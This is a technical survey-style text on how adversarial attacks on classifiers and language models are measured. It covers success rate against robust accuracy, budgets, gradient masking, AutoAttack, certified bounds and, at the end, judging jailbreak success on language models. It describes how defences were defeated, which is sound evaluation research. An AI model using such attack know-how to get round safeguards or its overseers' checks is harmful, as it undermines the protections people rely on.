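For security, an attack matters if it changes what the system does. If the system acts on the top label, label change is the right measure and attack 2 has failed. Some labels may be more serious than others, though. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of attacks on language models that analyse malware, uses four verdicts, from 0 (benign) to 3 (malicious). Its strict measure counts only a change from malicious to benign, its soft measure counts any downgrade from malicious, and another gives the number of steps the verdict moves. A system may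 also act on confidence, for instance by sending uncertain answers to a person. Attack 2 would then matter, because it lowers the confidence from 87% to 40%. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) that attacks could reverse the confidence ranking of right and wrong answers without changing any answers.

Diagnosing an attack requires a measure that still responds when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The margin and the logit difference that Zhang and Nanda recommend both do, and the logit difference has the further advantage of keeping the same competing class throughout. Neither would detect a change confined to the other classes. KL divergence would, so it is a useful check when nobody knows in advance which classes an attack will affect. Both kinds of measurement should be taken on the same network at a fixed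 scale.

An attacker needs to optimise a measure with a usable gradient. Label change has none, because it stays constant until the label flips. KL divergence from the clean output has a gradient of zero at the original picture, because the divergence is at its minimum there, so TRADES starts its search from a slightly noisy copy. Probabilities barely change with the input when the classifier is very confident. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on MNIST. Attacks that used the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit always succeeded. For targets of average difficulty, attacks that used the same gap between probabilities succeeded only 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how they kept pixel values in range. Attacks that used cross-entropy also always succeeded, but their perturbations were about a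 quarter longer than those from the logit gap.

An attack can be guided by one measure and scored by another. A step from the clean logits to those of attack 2 removes most of the margin. An attack guided by cross-entropy would accept that step, but one guided by the difference-of-logits ratio would reject it. Croce and Hein therefore run attacks with both objectives, and count the model as fooled on a picture if any of the attacks changes the label.

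## How is the effect summarised over a whole test set?

Papers usually compress thousands of single attacks into one of two percentages, the attack success rate or robust accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the pictures that the model classifies correctly to begin with, so their success rate is the share of those pictures that turn wrong. Robust accuracy is still a share of all pictures, which links the two figures:

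robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

where clean accuracy is the share of all pictures that the model gets right without an attack.

Because clean accuracy affects only one of the two figures, they can rank models differently. Suppose model A has a clean accuracy of 95% and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 pictures, A gets 950 right and the attack flips 380 of them, which leaves 570, or 57%. Model B has a clean accuracy of 80% and a success rate of 30%. It gets 800 right, loses 240 and keeps 560, or 56%. The attack works less often on B, but A still gives more correct answers under attack. (With 1,000 pictures, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gap in robust accuracy could easily be chance. The gap in success rate could not.)

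The same happens with real networks. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained many versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. The version trained with TRADES had a clean accuracy of 83.3% and a robust accuracy of 49.0%. A version trained with adversarial logit pairing, which also penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, had a clean accuracy of 74.0% and a robust accuracy of 48.4%. TRADES had slightly higher robust accuracy, but by the formula above, the attack success rate was 41% against TRADES and 35% against the other version.

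Robust accuracy is the better measure for choosing a model, because it counts every wrong answer, whatever its cause. The attack success rate can make a useless model look good, because it is zero for a classifier that gives every picture the same label. Either measure works for comparing attacks on a single model, since clean accuracy is fixed and both rank the attacks in the same order.

### Which cases count?

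Not everyone computes the success rate this way. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count every input that the model misclassifies after the perturbation, including those it would have misclassified anyway. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which the OECD does not vet, divides successful attacks by all attempts, and doesn't require the model to have been right beforehand. For models A and B, assuming that pictures they got wrong at the start stay wrong, this gives three different "success rates":

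| What the rate counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, out of pictures right at the start | 40% | 30% |
| Right to wrong, out of all pictures | 38% | 24% |
| Wrong after the attack, out of all pictures | 43% | 44% |

The last version is just 100% minus robust accuracy, and it reverses the order of the models.

"Attempts" is also ambiguous. If an attacker tries ten random starting points on each picture and exactly one of them works, the success rate is 10% when each starting point counts as an attempt and 100% when each picture does.

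Success has at least three definitions, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out. Depending on the definition, an attack succeeds if the model gives the attacked input a label that differs from its label for the original, that is wrong for the original, or that is wrong for the attacked input itself. If a model calls a dog a cat and the attack changes the answer to "dog", the attack succeeds only under the first definition. If a perturbation really turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 and the model answers "8", the attack succeeds only under the first two. The three definitions nearly always agree for an accurate model and small perturbations, but differ more often for weak models or large perturbation budgets.

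### How small a change is enough?

An attack's success rate depends on its budget, the largest change it may make to a picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, points out that an attack with no such limit should always succeed, so the useful measurement is how much it had to change each picture to produce a wrong label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the average size of the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

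The guidelines recommend the mean or the median, but the two can rank models differently. Suppose the smallest changes that fool one model are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4.6 on five pictures, and those that fool another are 0.5 on all five. The first model has the higher mean (1.0 against 0.5) but the lower median (0.1 against 0.5). Leaving out failed searches removes the most resistant pictures and makes the model look weaker than it is. The median avoids this problem if we rank failures as the largest changes and the search succeeded on more than half of the pictures.

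A curve of robust accuracy against budget keeps all of this information. If d is the smallest change that makes the model wrong on a picture, with d = 0 for pictures it already gets wrong, then

robust accuracy at budget ε = share of pictures with d > ε

If five pictures have distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the curve starts at the clean accuracy of 80% and drops to 60% at a budget of 0.2, 40% at 0.4, 20% at 0.6 and zero at 0.8. It falls below 50% at 0.4, the median distance. The area under the curve is 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.4, which is also the mean distance. The area equals the mean for any set of distances.

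Once the distances are known, sorting them is enough to draw the curve, without running more attacks. The guidelines advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. A search may miss the smallest perturbation, so the true curve may be lower than the measured one.

### When the curves cross

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give a simple example of how a single budget misleads. In a version with numbers, models C and D both classify every unaltered picture correctly. Fooling C takes a change of 1.5 on every picture, while fooling D takes a change of only 0.5 on half of the pictures and 3 on the other half.

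| Budget | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 0% |

C seems twice as robust as D at a budget of 1, but has no robustness left at a budget of 2. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two sets of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust than the other at every budget in the first set and less robust at every budget in the second.

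They also found crossings in five small networks trained on CIFAR-10. These are the robust accuracies under L∞ attacks:

| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin penalty with adversarial training | Margin penalty for two norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

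Adversarial training is the best of the methods at a budget of 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255, and papers commonly use budgets throughout this range. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one budget. Risse and colleagues also noticed that the curve of a network trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. They suspect that training moved the decision boundary just past the test distance, which a single test at 0.1 could not reveal.

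The curves of newer defences still often cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models at a range of budgets. Under L2 attacks, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under L∞ attacks, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some movement is unavoidable, because at very small budgets models are ranked almost entirely by clean accuracy. Under L∞ attacks, only one pair of curves crossed beyond the standard budget, so the usual leaderboard is less misleading for these attacks than the number of moves suggests.

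They propose ranking models by the area under the curve instead. Each model's area is divided by that of an imaginary model which, on each picture, is as hard to fool as whichever real model in the group is hardest to fool on that picture. Since the area equals the mean distance, the resulting score is the model's mean distance as a share of the imaginary model's. On CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks, one model had 70.3% robust accuracy at the standard budget of 0.5 and another had 58.9%. The second model's curve was higher at larger budgets, so its area score was slightly higher, at 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

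Using the area removes the need to choose a single budget, but it still involves a choice to give every budget equal weight, up to the point where the imaginary model fails too. Model D has a larger area than model C (1.75 against 1.5), but someone who expects only changes smaller than 1 should still prefer C. Scionis and colleagues accept that the area doesn't show where on the curve a model is strong, and advise looking at the budgets that matter for the intended use.

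### Worst case or random noise?

Robust accuracy counts a picture as lost if the attack finds even one damaging perturbation within the budget. For accidental disturbances, such as sensor noise, it matters more how many of the possible perturbations do damage. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that the model stays right when a perturbation is drawn at random:

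PR(x) = probability that the model is right on x + δ, for random δ within a given radius

They average this over the pictures that the model gets right without noise. The table gives their results for three versions of the ResNet-18, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.1 per value. The columns marked "all" show the average multiplied by clean accuracy. This calculation ignores the few errors that noise might correct.

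| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.03, all | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 61.7% | 58.5% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 96.6% | 81.0% |

The ordinary network scores 0% against AutoAttack and 97.6% against noise of 0.03. Both can be true because every picture has small perturbations that damage it, but these make up a tiny share of the possible perturbations. The 97.6% is higher than the network's clean accuracy only because the two figures have different denominators.

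Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it. This is true for the pictures each network classifies correctly without noise. Over all pictures, however, the adversarially trained network is the worst of the three with noise of 0.03, because its clean accuracy is 11 points lower than the ordinary network's. With noise of 0.1, it is the best of the three by both measures.

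An average can also hide how failures are distributed. One model may fail on 1% of random perturbations of every picture, while another fails on every perturbation of 1% of pictures and never on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 99%. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) sets a tolerance ρ and counts a picture as robust if the model fails on at most a share ρ of its perturbations. With ρ = 0.1%, the first model is robust on no pictures and the second on 99% of them. Lowering ρ towards zero moves the measure towards the worst case. For the ordinary ResNet-18 with noise of 0.03, the share of robust pictures was 95.0% at a tolerance of 10% and 89.8% at 1%.

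The summary figure also depends on which pictures are in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues report that the code for the 2022 method included pictures that the model had misclassified before any noise was added, and they removed these in their own tests. Including them isn't a mistake in itself, since robust accuracy also counts them, but figures computed with and without them aren't comparable.

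None of these averages reliably measures the risk from an attacker, because an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of random perturbations to a particular picture fool a model, someone who tests 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, without using a gradient.

### How much did the input have to change?

A 90% success rate is less alarming if the attack obviously damages the input, so a report of the rate must also give the size of the perturbation. The norm used to measure that size makes a large difference to how models rank. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, a model trained against L∞ attacks ranked first of 20 by area with the L∞ norm but 16th with L2. A model trained against L1 attacks ranked first with L1 and 16th with L∞.

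Norms also say little about what a person would notice. Brightening every value in a grey picture by 8/255 and adding speckle that moves each value up or down by 8/255 give perturbations of the same size in every norm, but the speckle looks like damage and the brightening may go unseen. Researchers therefore add measures of image similarity. A common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For values between 0 and 1 it is

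PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared change)

which gives 42 decibels if every value changes by 2/255 and 30 if every value changes by 8/255. Despite its use as a measure of picture quality, PSNR is only the L2 norm on another scale, so it can't tell speckle from brightening. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and can. LPIPS and DISTS compare the two pictures' activations inside a neural network. They come closer to human judgement, but a low score still doesn't prove that people would miss the change.

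Curl and colleagues tested how such measures relate to attack success by running seven attacks on four medical image datasets, using seven networks and five L∞ budgets, for 3,500 combinations in all. Success rate had almost no correlation with L2 size (0.03), PSNR (−0.04) or SSIM (−0.11). When they raised the budget from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate of attacks transferred between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. They concluded that success is largely independent of perturbation size.

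The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and did not retrain them on the medical pictures. The networks probably misclassified many pictures before any attack, and under the study's definition, all of those count as successes. If a network is wrong on 75% of pictures before the attack, its "success rate" will be about 75% even when the attack does nothing. Vision transformers attacked directly had success rates of at least 99.5% at every budget, so the rates varied too little to show a correlation. In the networks that Risse and colleagues tested, by contrast, robust accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew. The study is still right on the narrower point that two attacks with the same success rate can damage the picture to very different degrees.

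Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, show this more convincingly, using only pictures the models had classified correctly. An L1 budget limits the total change but not how it is spread. With a budget of 4, an attacker could change four values by the full range from 0 to 1, or about 128 values by 8/255 each. L1 attacks tend to make a few large changes. Shirian and colleagues kept the L1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single value, then looked for the smallest cap that preserved at least 95% of the original success rate.

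In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained model, a cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the attack's success. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, partly because the caps were chosen to keep at least 95%, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate from 89% to 85% and its LPIPS distance by about 68%. The 89% success rate at a fixed L1 budget therefore doesn't show whether the attack needed the large, visible changes it made.

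Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on the same pictures, limiting its total change to the amount the capped attack had used. On the ResNet-50, the median largest change was still 0.457 without the cap, compared with 0.016 with it, so a smaller total change doesn't explain the difference. Applying the cap during the search also worked better than applying it afterwards. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, two attacks each had a 92% success rate with the cap built into the search, but 47% and 4% when the researchers trimmed finished perturbations to it.

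Adversarially trained models varied much more. On two models trained against L∞ attacks, one of the L1 attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This makes sense because such training builds resistance to small changes spread over many values, and a cap mostly limits the attacker to changes of that kind.

An attack on a vision transformer succeeded 63.5% of the time with no cap on the perturbation and 78.8% of the time with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped search had missed perturbations that would have worked. The lower success rate without the cap was therefore due to the search rather than the model.

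## Does a failed attack show that the model is robust?

Any attack can miss perturbations that would have worked, as the uncapped search on the vision transformer did. Robust accuracy is meant to be the share of pictures for which no damaging perturbation exists within the budget, but an experiment can only measure the share for which its attack found none. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, which a stronger attack may lower.

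A model's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack fools it on 300 of those, which gives a robust accuracy of 60%. A second attack fools it on only 250 of the 900, which gives 65%. But the first attack had failed on 100 of those 250, so together the two attacks fool the model on 400 pictures, and its true robust accuracy is at most 50%.

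Raising the number of failed attacks never produces a lower bound. That takes a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, and researchers call the share of pictures with such a proof (and a correct label) the certified accuracy:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under an attack

### When the gradient gives no help

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient, so they fail when the gradient is zero or points the wrong way. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes this as gradient masking, where the damaging perturbation still exists but the network's gradients don't help to find it.

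Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, uses a staircase function to show the problem, which can be illustrated with a single input, x. Suppose a model's margin is 0.65 − x. At x = 0.55 the margin is 0.10, so the model's answer is correct, and an attacker has to raise x by more than 0.10 to make it wrong. Now suppose a "defence" rounds x up to the next tenth before it reaches the model. The model receives 0.6, and its margin is 0.05. If the attacker raises x by just over 0.05, the model receives 0.7, the margin drops to −0.05, and the answer is wrong.

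The defence has halved the distance to an error, from 0.10 to 0.05. But the output is constant between 0.5 and 0.6, so the gradient is zero, and an attack that starts at 0.55 and follows the gradient never moves. With a budget of 0.08, the attack would fail and the defended model would appear robust, although only the undefended model is robust at that budget. Random starting points would let the attack succeed here, since 19% of the allowed range lies above 0.60. They help much less when the input has thousands of values, because random changes mostly cancel out.

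Masking can also happen by accident. If the correct class's logit is 200 higher than the runner-up's, softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero too. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. PGD did little damage until they divided the logits by a constant.

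### Defences that failed under better attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. They built attacks that got around the masking and stayed within the limits set in the original papers. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training.

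They also listed signs that a test has run into masking:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one with full access, who could have used the same method.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none, as in the staircase example.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack still fails on some pictures when there is no limit on the perturbation.

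Each of these means that the search is at fault, but their absence doesn't show that the search is good. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and looking for a way to measure it directly, so that researchers wouldn't have to design a new attack for every suspicious network.

The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each well below the published figure, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. In most cases the defended network was no more robust than an undefended one.

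The researchers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate for defences in general. They didn't choose them by result, though, and they report every one they selected. They claim only that the tests couldn't show that the ideas behind the defences have any value, not that the ideas are worthless.

The tools for better tests already existed. Many papers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out what attacking the new defence required. Others used an objective that could be fully optimised without causing an error. In the three-class example from earlier, one perturbation raised the cross-entropy loss more but left the label correct, while the other changed the label. A search for the highest loss would return the first perturbation, so the test would wrongly count that picture as robust.

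Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender who claims robustness has to show that no attack can succeed, since one successful attack refutes the claim.

### AutoAttack

A standard test can't replace an adaptive one, but it can catch careless evaluations. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed for this purpose, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

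1. A version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step of twice the budget, and halves the step whenever fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have helped or progress has stalled. After each cut it returns to the best point so far.
2. The same search with a targeted form of the difference-of-logits ratio, which ignores the scale of the logits. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
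3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the output scores, for up to 5,000 queries per picture.

A network counts as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under attacks with an L∞ budget of about 8/255. One network uses adversarial training, one replaces the usual loss function, and one keeps only the k largest activations in each layer, which makes its output change abruptly as the input changes.

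| Network | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Different loss function | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| k largest activations | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The second network has no robustness, but the first attack alone would have made it look twice as robust as the adversarially trained one. On the third network, FAB didn't change the classification of a single picture. Square Attack did best there, and it is one of the signs of gradient masking when an attack that doesn't use gradients beats those that do.

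For all but one of 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the reported one, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD.

The adversarially trained network lost only three points. It has withstood many different attacks, which is good evidence that it is robust, and much better evidence than a single failed attack, but it is not proof.

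### The current figures

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and lowers a model's score if an adaptive attack reduces its accuracy further. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, the organisers ask outside researchers to supply such attacks, especially when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. They also restrict which models may enter, to keep out defences that merely block gradients.

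In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 73.7% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and got 93.7% of unaltered pictures right. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), which compares robust and ordinary networks, gives figures for two other common tests. The middle column of the table below shows the best networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2020, when they had only one network for the ImageNet budget.

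| Dataset and budget | Best tested in 2020 | Leading figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 59.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 72.9% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 27.6% | 64% |

These figures are all upper bounds, and an overestimate can change the order at the top of the ranking. The second-place network on CIFAR-10 is the leading network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the activations. It scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, 1.6 points above the leading network, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced that to 73.1%, 0.6 points below the leading network. With 10,000 pictures, that difference is too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, but these figures no longer give any evidence that it helps. The overestimate was far smaller than those of 2018 and 2020, but it was larger than the apparent gain. The 87.3% in the table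 also comes from a network with MeanSparse, so it deserves some caution.

Small changes to the test can have similar effects. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack as too weak to matter and used only 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. Sampling alone could explain that difference, because an accuracy near 70% measured on 2,500 images has a standard error of 0.9 points.

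Making a network robust also still lowers its ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, *VanillaBench* found that robust networks were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks with matching architectures.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with 300 million extra synthetic images. They predict that robustness will level off at about 90%, based on how it grew with scale. From a small test, they estimated that people's accuracy on the attacked pictures would also level off near 90%, because some of the perturbations had changed what the picture showed. If that is right, a model could get a perfect score at this budget only by giving answers that people disagree with.

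### No attack is best everywhere

AutoAttack uses four attacks, but a different set might have worked better on other problems. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) broke well-known attacks into components, such as the loss function, the starting point and the rule for taking steps. They recombined these components into 576 attacks, all but eight of them new. They tested the attacks on seven datasets, including handwritten digits, photographs, network traffic and malware, using three norms and both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

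To compare the attacks, they plotted model accuracy against budget for each one. They then defined a hypothetical attack that does as well as the best real attack at every budget, so its curve is the lower envelope of the real curves. Each real attack's score is the area between its curve and this envelope, and a smaller area is better. No real attack matched the envelope at every budget.

The rankings changed most between norms. How much they changed between datasets depended on how similar the tasks were. With the L∞ norm, the attacks that worked best on handwritten digits also worked best on pictures of clothing, and the rankings for two sets of network traffic were nearly the same. Rankings from CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to any other dataset. Adversarial training could also change the order greatly. In one L2 comparison on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model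 had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one.

Studies can seem to disagree about which loss makes an attack stronger because they test different models. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, Sheatsley and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat the logit ratio in 96% of comparisons, but in only about half on ordinary models. They suggest that an attack does well when it uses the loss the model was trained with. Croce and Hein found the logit ratio stronger on average, but their average included networks with masked gradients, on which cross-entropy failed badly.

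The ranking also depends on how success is defined. Two of the known attacks, DeepFool and FAB, lowered accuracy on the digits with almost no perturbation, but neither pushed it below 1%. Both therefore came near the bottom when the researchers ranked attacks by the budget needed to reach that level. Adding computing time to the attacker's budget changed the L0 rankings considerably but hardly changed the L∞ rankings. The envelope shows only the best results from these 576 attacks, so it too gives an upper bound on robustness.

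### Certified lower bounds

Randomised smoothing is a way to get a guarantee for a large network without analysing its layers. It builds a new classifier from the old one. To classify a picture, it adds random noise to many copies, with a standard deviation of σ for every pixel value, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

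radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls.

In one example, the network labels 950 of 1,000 noisy copies of a picture (σ = 0.25) "pig". The true probability could be lower than 95%, but a standard calculation gives 99.9% confidence that it is at least 92%. Φ⁻¹(0.92) is 1.405, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.405, or about 0.35.

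A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof assumes the worst arrangement of the network's errors, in which every input that the network doesn't classify as "pig" lies beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. If 92% of the cloud is on the "pig" side, that boundary is 1.405 standard deviations from the centre, so the cloud has to move 0.35 before "pig" loses its majority. Any other arrangement of the errors needs a longer shift. The proof doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't invalidate it.

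The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the network inside it. The certified radius is also small compared with the noise, which has a typical L2 length of 14 on a 32 × 32 colour picture. A larger σ extends the radius only if the network can still classify the noisier copies as a pig. More samples can also extend it, up to a point. At the same level of confidence, the radius is 0.62 if all 1,000 copies get the same label and 0.95 if all 100,000 do. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.7, so none of these certificates would cover the usual L∞ test on CIFAR-10.

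In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed. But a model with low certified accuracy isn't necessarily weak. If its certified accuracy is below its accuracy under attack, the proof method may be failing to certify robustness that the model has, or the attacks may be missing adversarial examples that exist. We can't determine which from the gap alone.

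Sometimes the accuracy measured under attack is close to the certified minimum. One network for handwritten digits has a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3, obtained with a different kind of certificate. Its accuracy was 96.38% under the attack used in its original paper, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, so the network's robustness is unknown on only 64 of the 10,000 test digits. The first attack overstated the robust accuracy by at least 2.4 points.

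### The CLEVER score

Certificates are expensive or loose for many networks, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating a lower bound instead. Their score, CLEVER, starts from a theorem. If the correct class leads another class by m logits, and the steepest slope of that lead anywhere within a distance R of the picture is L, then an attacker needs a perturbation of at least

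m / L (or R, if that is smaller)

to make the other class win. For an L2 budget, the slope is the L2 length of the gradient. For an L∞ budget it is the L1 norm, as in the linear classifier. That classifier had a score of 1.5 and weights with an L1 norm of 61, so the bound is 0.024, or about 6/255, and it is exact.

In a deep network the slope varies from place to place, and nobody can check every point. CLEVER samples many points around the picture in batches and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of L. If the lead is 2 and the estimated slope is 8, the score is 0.25. But if the samples missed a narrow region with a slope of 20, the theorem guarantees only 0.10, and an attack with a perturbation of 0.15 might succeed.

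Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." With his staircase in front of the network, every sampled slope is zero, so CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant and highly robust. The theorem doesn't apply to a function with jumps, but it does apply if each jump is replaced with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up a ten-millionth of a single input's range, there is only a 2% chance that any of 200,000 samples will land on one. He added that rounding inside a computer can have the same effect as the staircase, and that the score comes with no warning when this happens.

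Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they had designed the score for people with full access to the network, who can see the rounding step and compute gradients as if it passed its input through unchanged. The score also uses logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients that softmax can cause. They tested this approach on 100 ImageNet pictures with a 121-layer network. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 when the network first reduced the number of colour levels, and 0.115 when it first compressed the picture as a JPEG. The masking therefore didn't inflate the score. An attack on the same pictures needed a change with an average L2 length of 0.206, which is above all three scores.

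This answers the staircase example but not Goodfellow's underlying objection. He had already accepted that a user who knows about the masking can remove it, and he was concerned about the user who doesn't know. Also, the fact that the scores are lower than the attack's perturbations on average doesn't show that they are lower bounds for individual pictures. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the score for the least likely class averaged 0.057 and the attack's perturbation averaged 0.310. The smallest damaging perturbation could average anything up to 0.310, including less than 0.057.

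## How is the effect measured when the output is text or a series of actions?

A language model's reply has no single correct label, so checking whether an attack succeeded is harder than with an image classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers who used to count misclassifications now have to decide which replies are harmful, without a formal definition of harm.

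Language models also usually pick each token at random, according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A person, a simple rule or another model has to judge whether each reply means the attack worked. The judge needs a cut-off, because a reply can be a refusal, a hint at an answer, instructions that would fail, or instructions that would work. An attack success rate therefore depends on how many replies the attacker may collect, who or what judges them, and what counts as harm, as well as on the attack and the model.

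### What is a success rate an estimate of?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of a wider quantity, the estimand. To define the estimand, researchers have to specify which replies would count as success, which population of requests they are interested in, and what the attacker knows and may do. The experiment then approximates the definition of success with a judge's decisions and the population with a fixed list of requests.

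They argue that two success rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare their estimands and if each rate measures its estimand accurately. Their analogy is a clinical trial. If researchers compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one, no number of patients would make the comparison fair.

A poor choice of requests can make a measurement misleading. One study tested models on 160 supposedly harmful requests and reported that attacks involving political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues later checked the ten political requests against the policy probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the ten only asked whether the model could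 do something. If a model answered such questions, the attacks would have a high success rate even though the model had done nothing its developer forbids.

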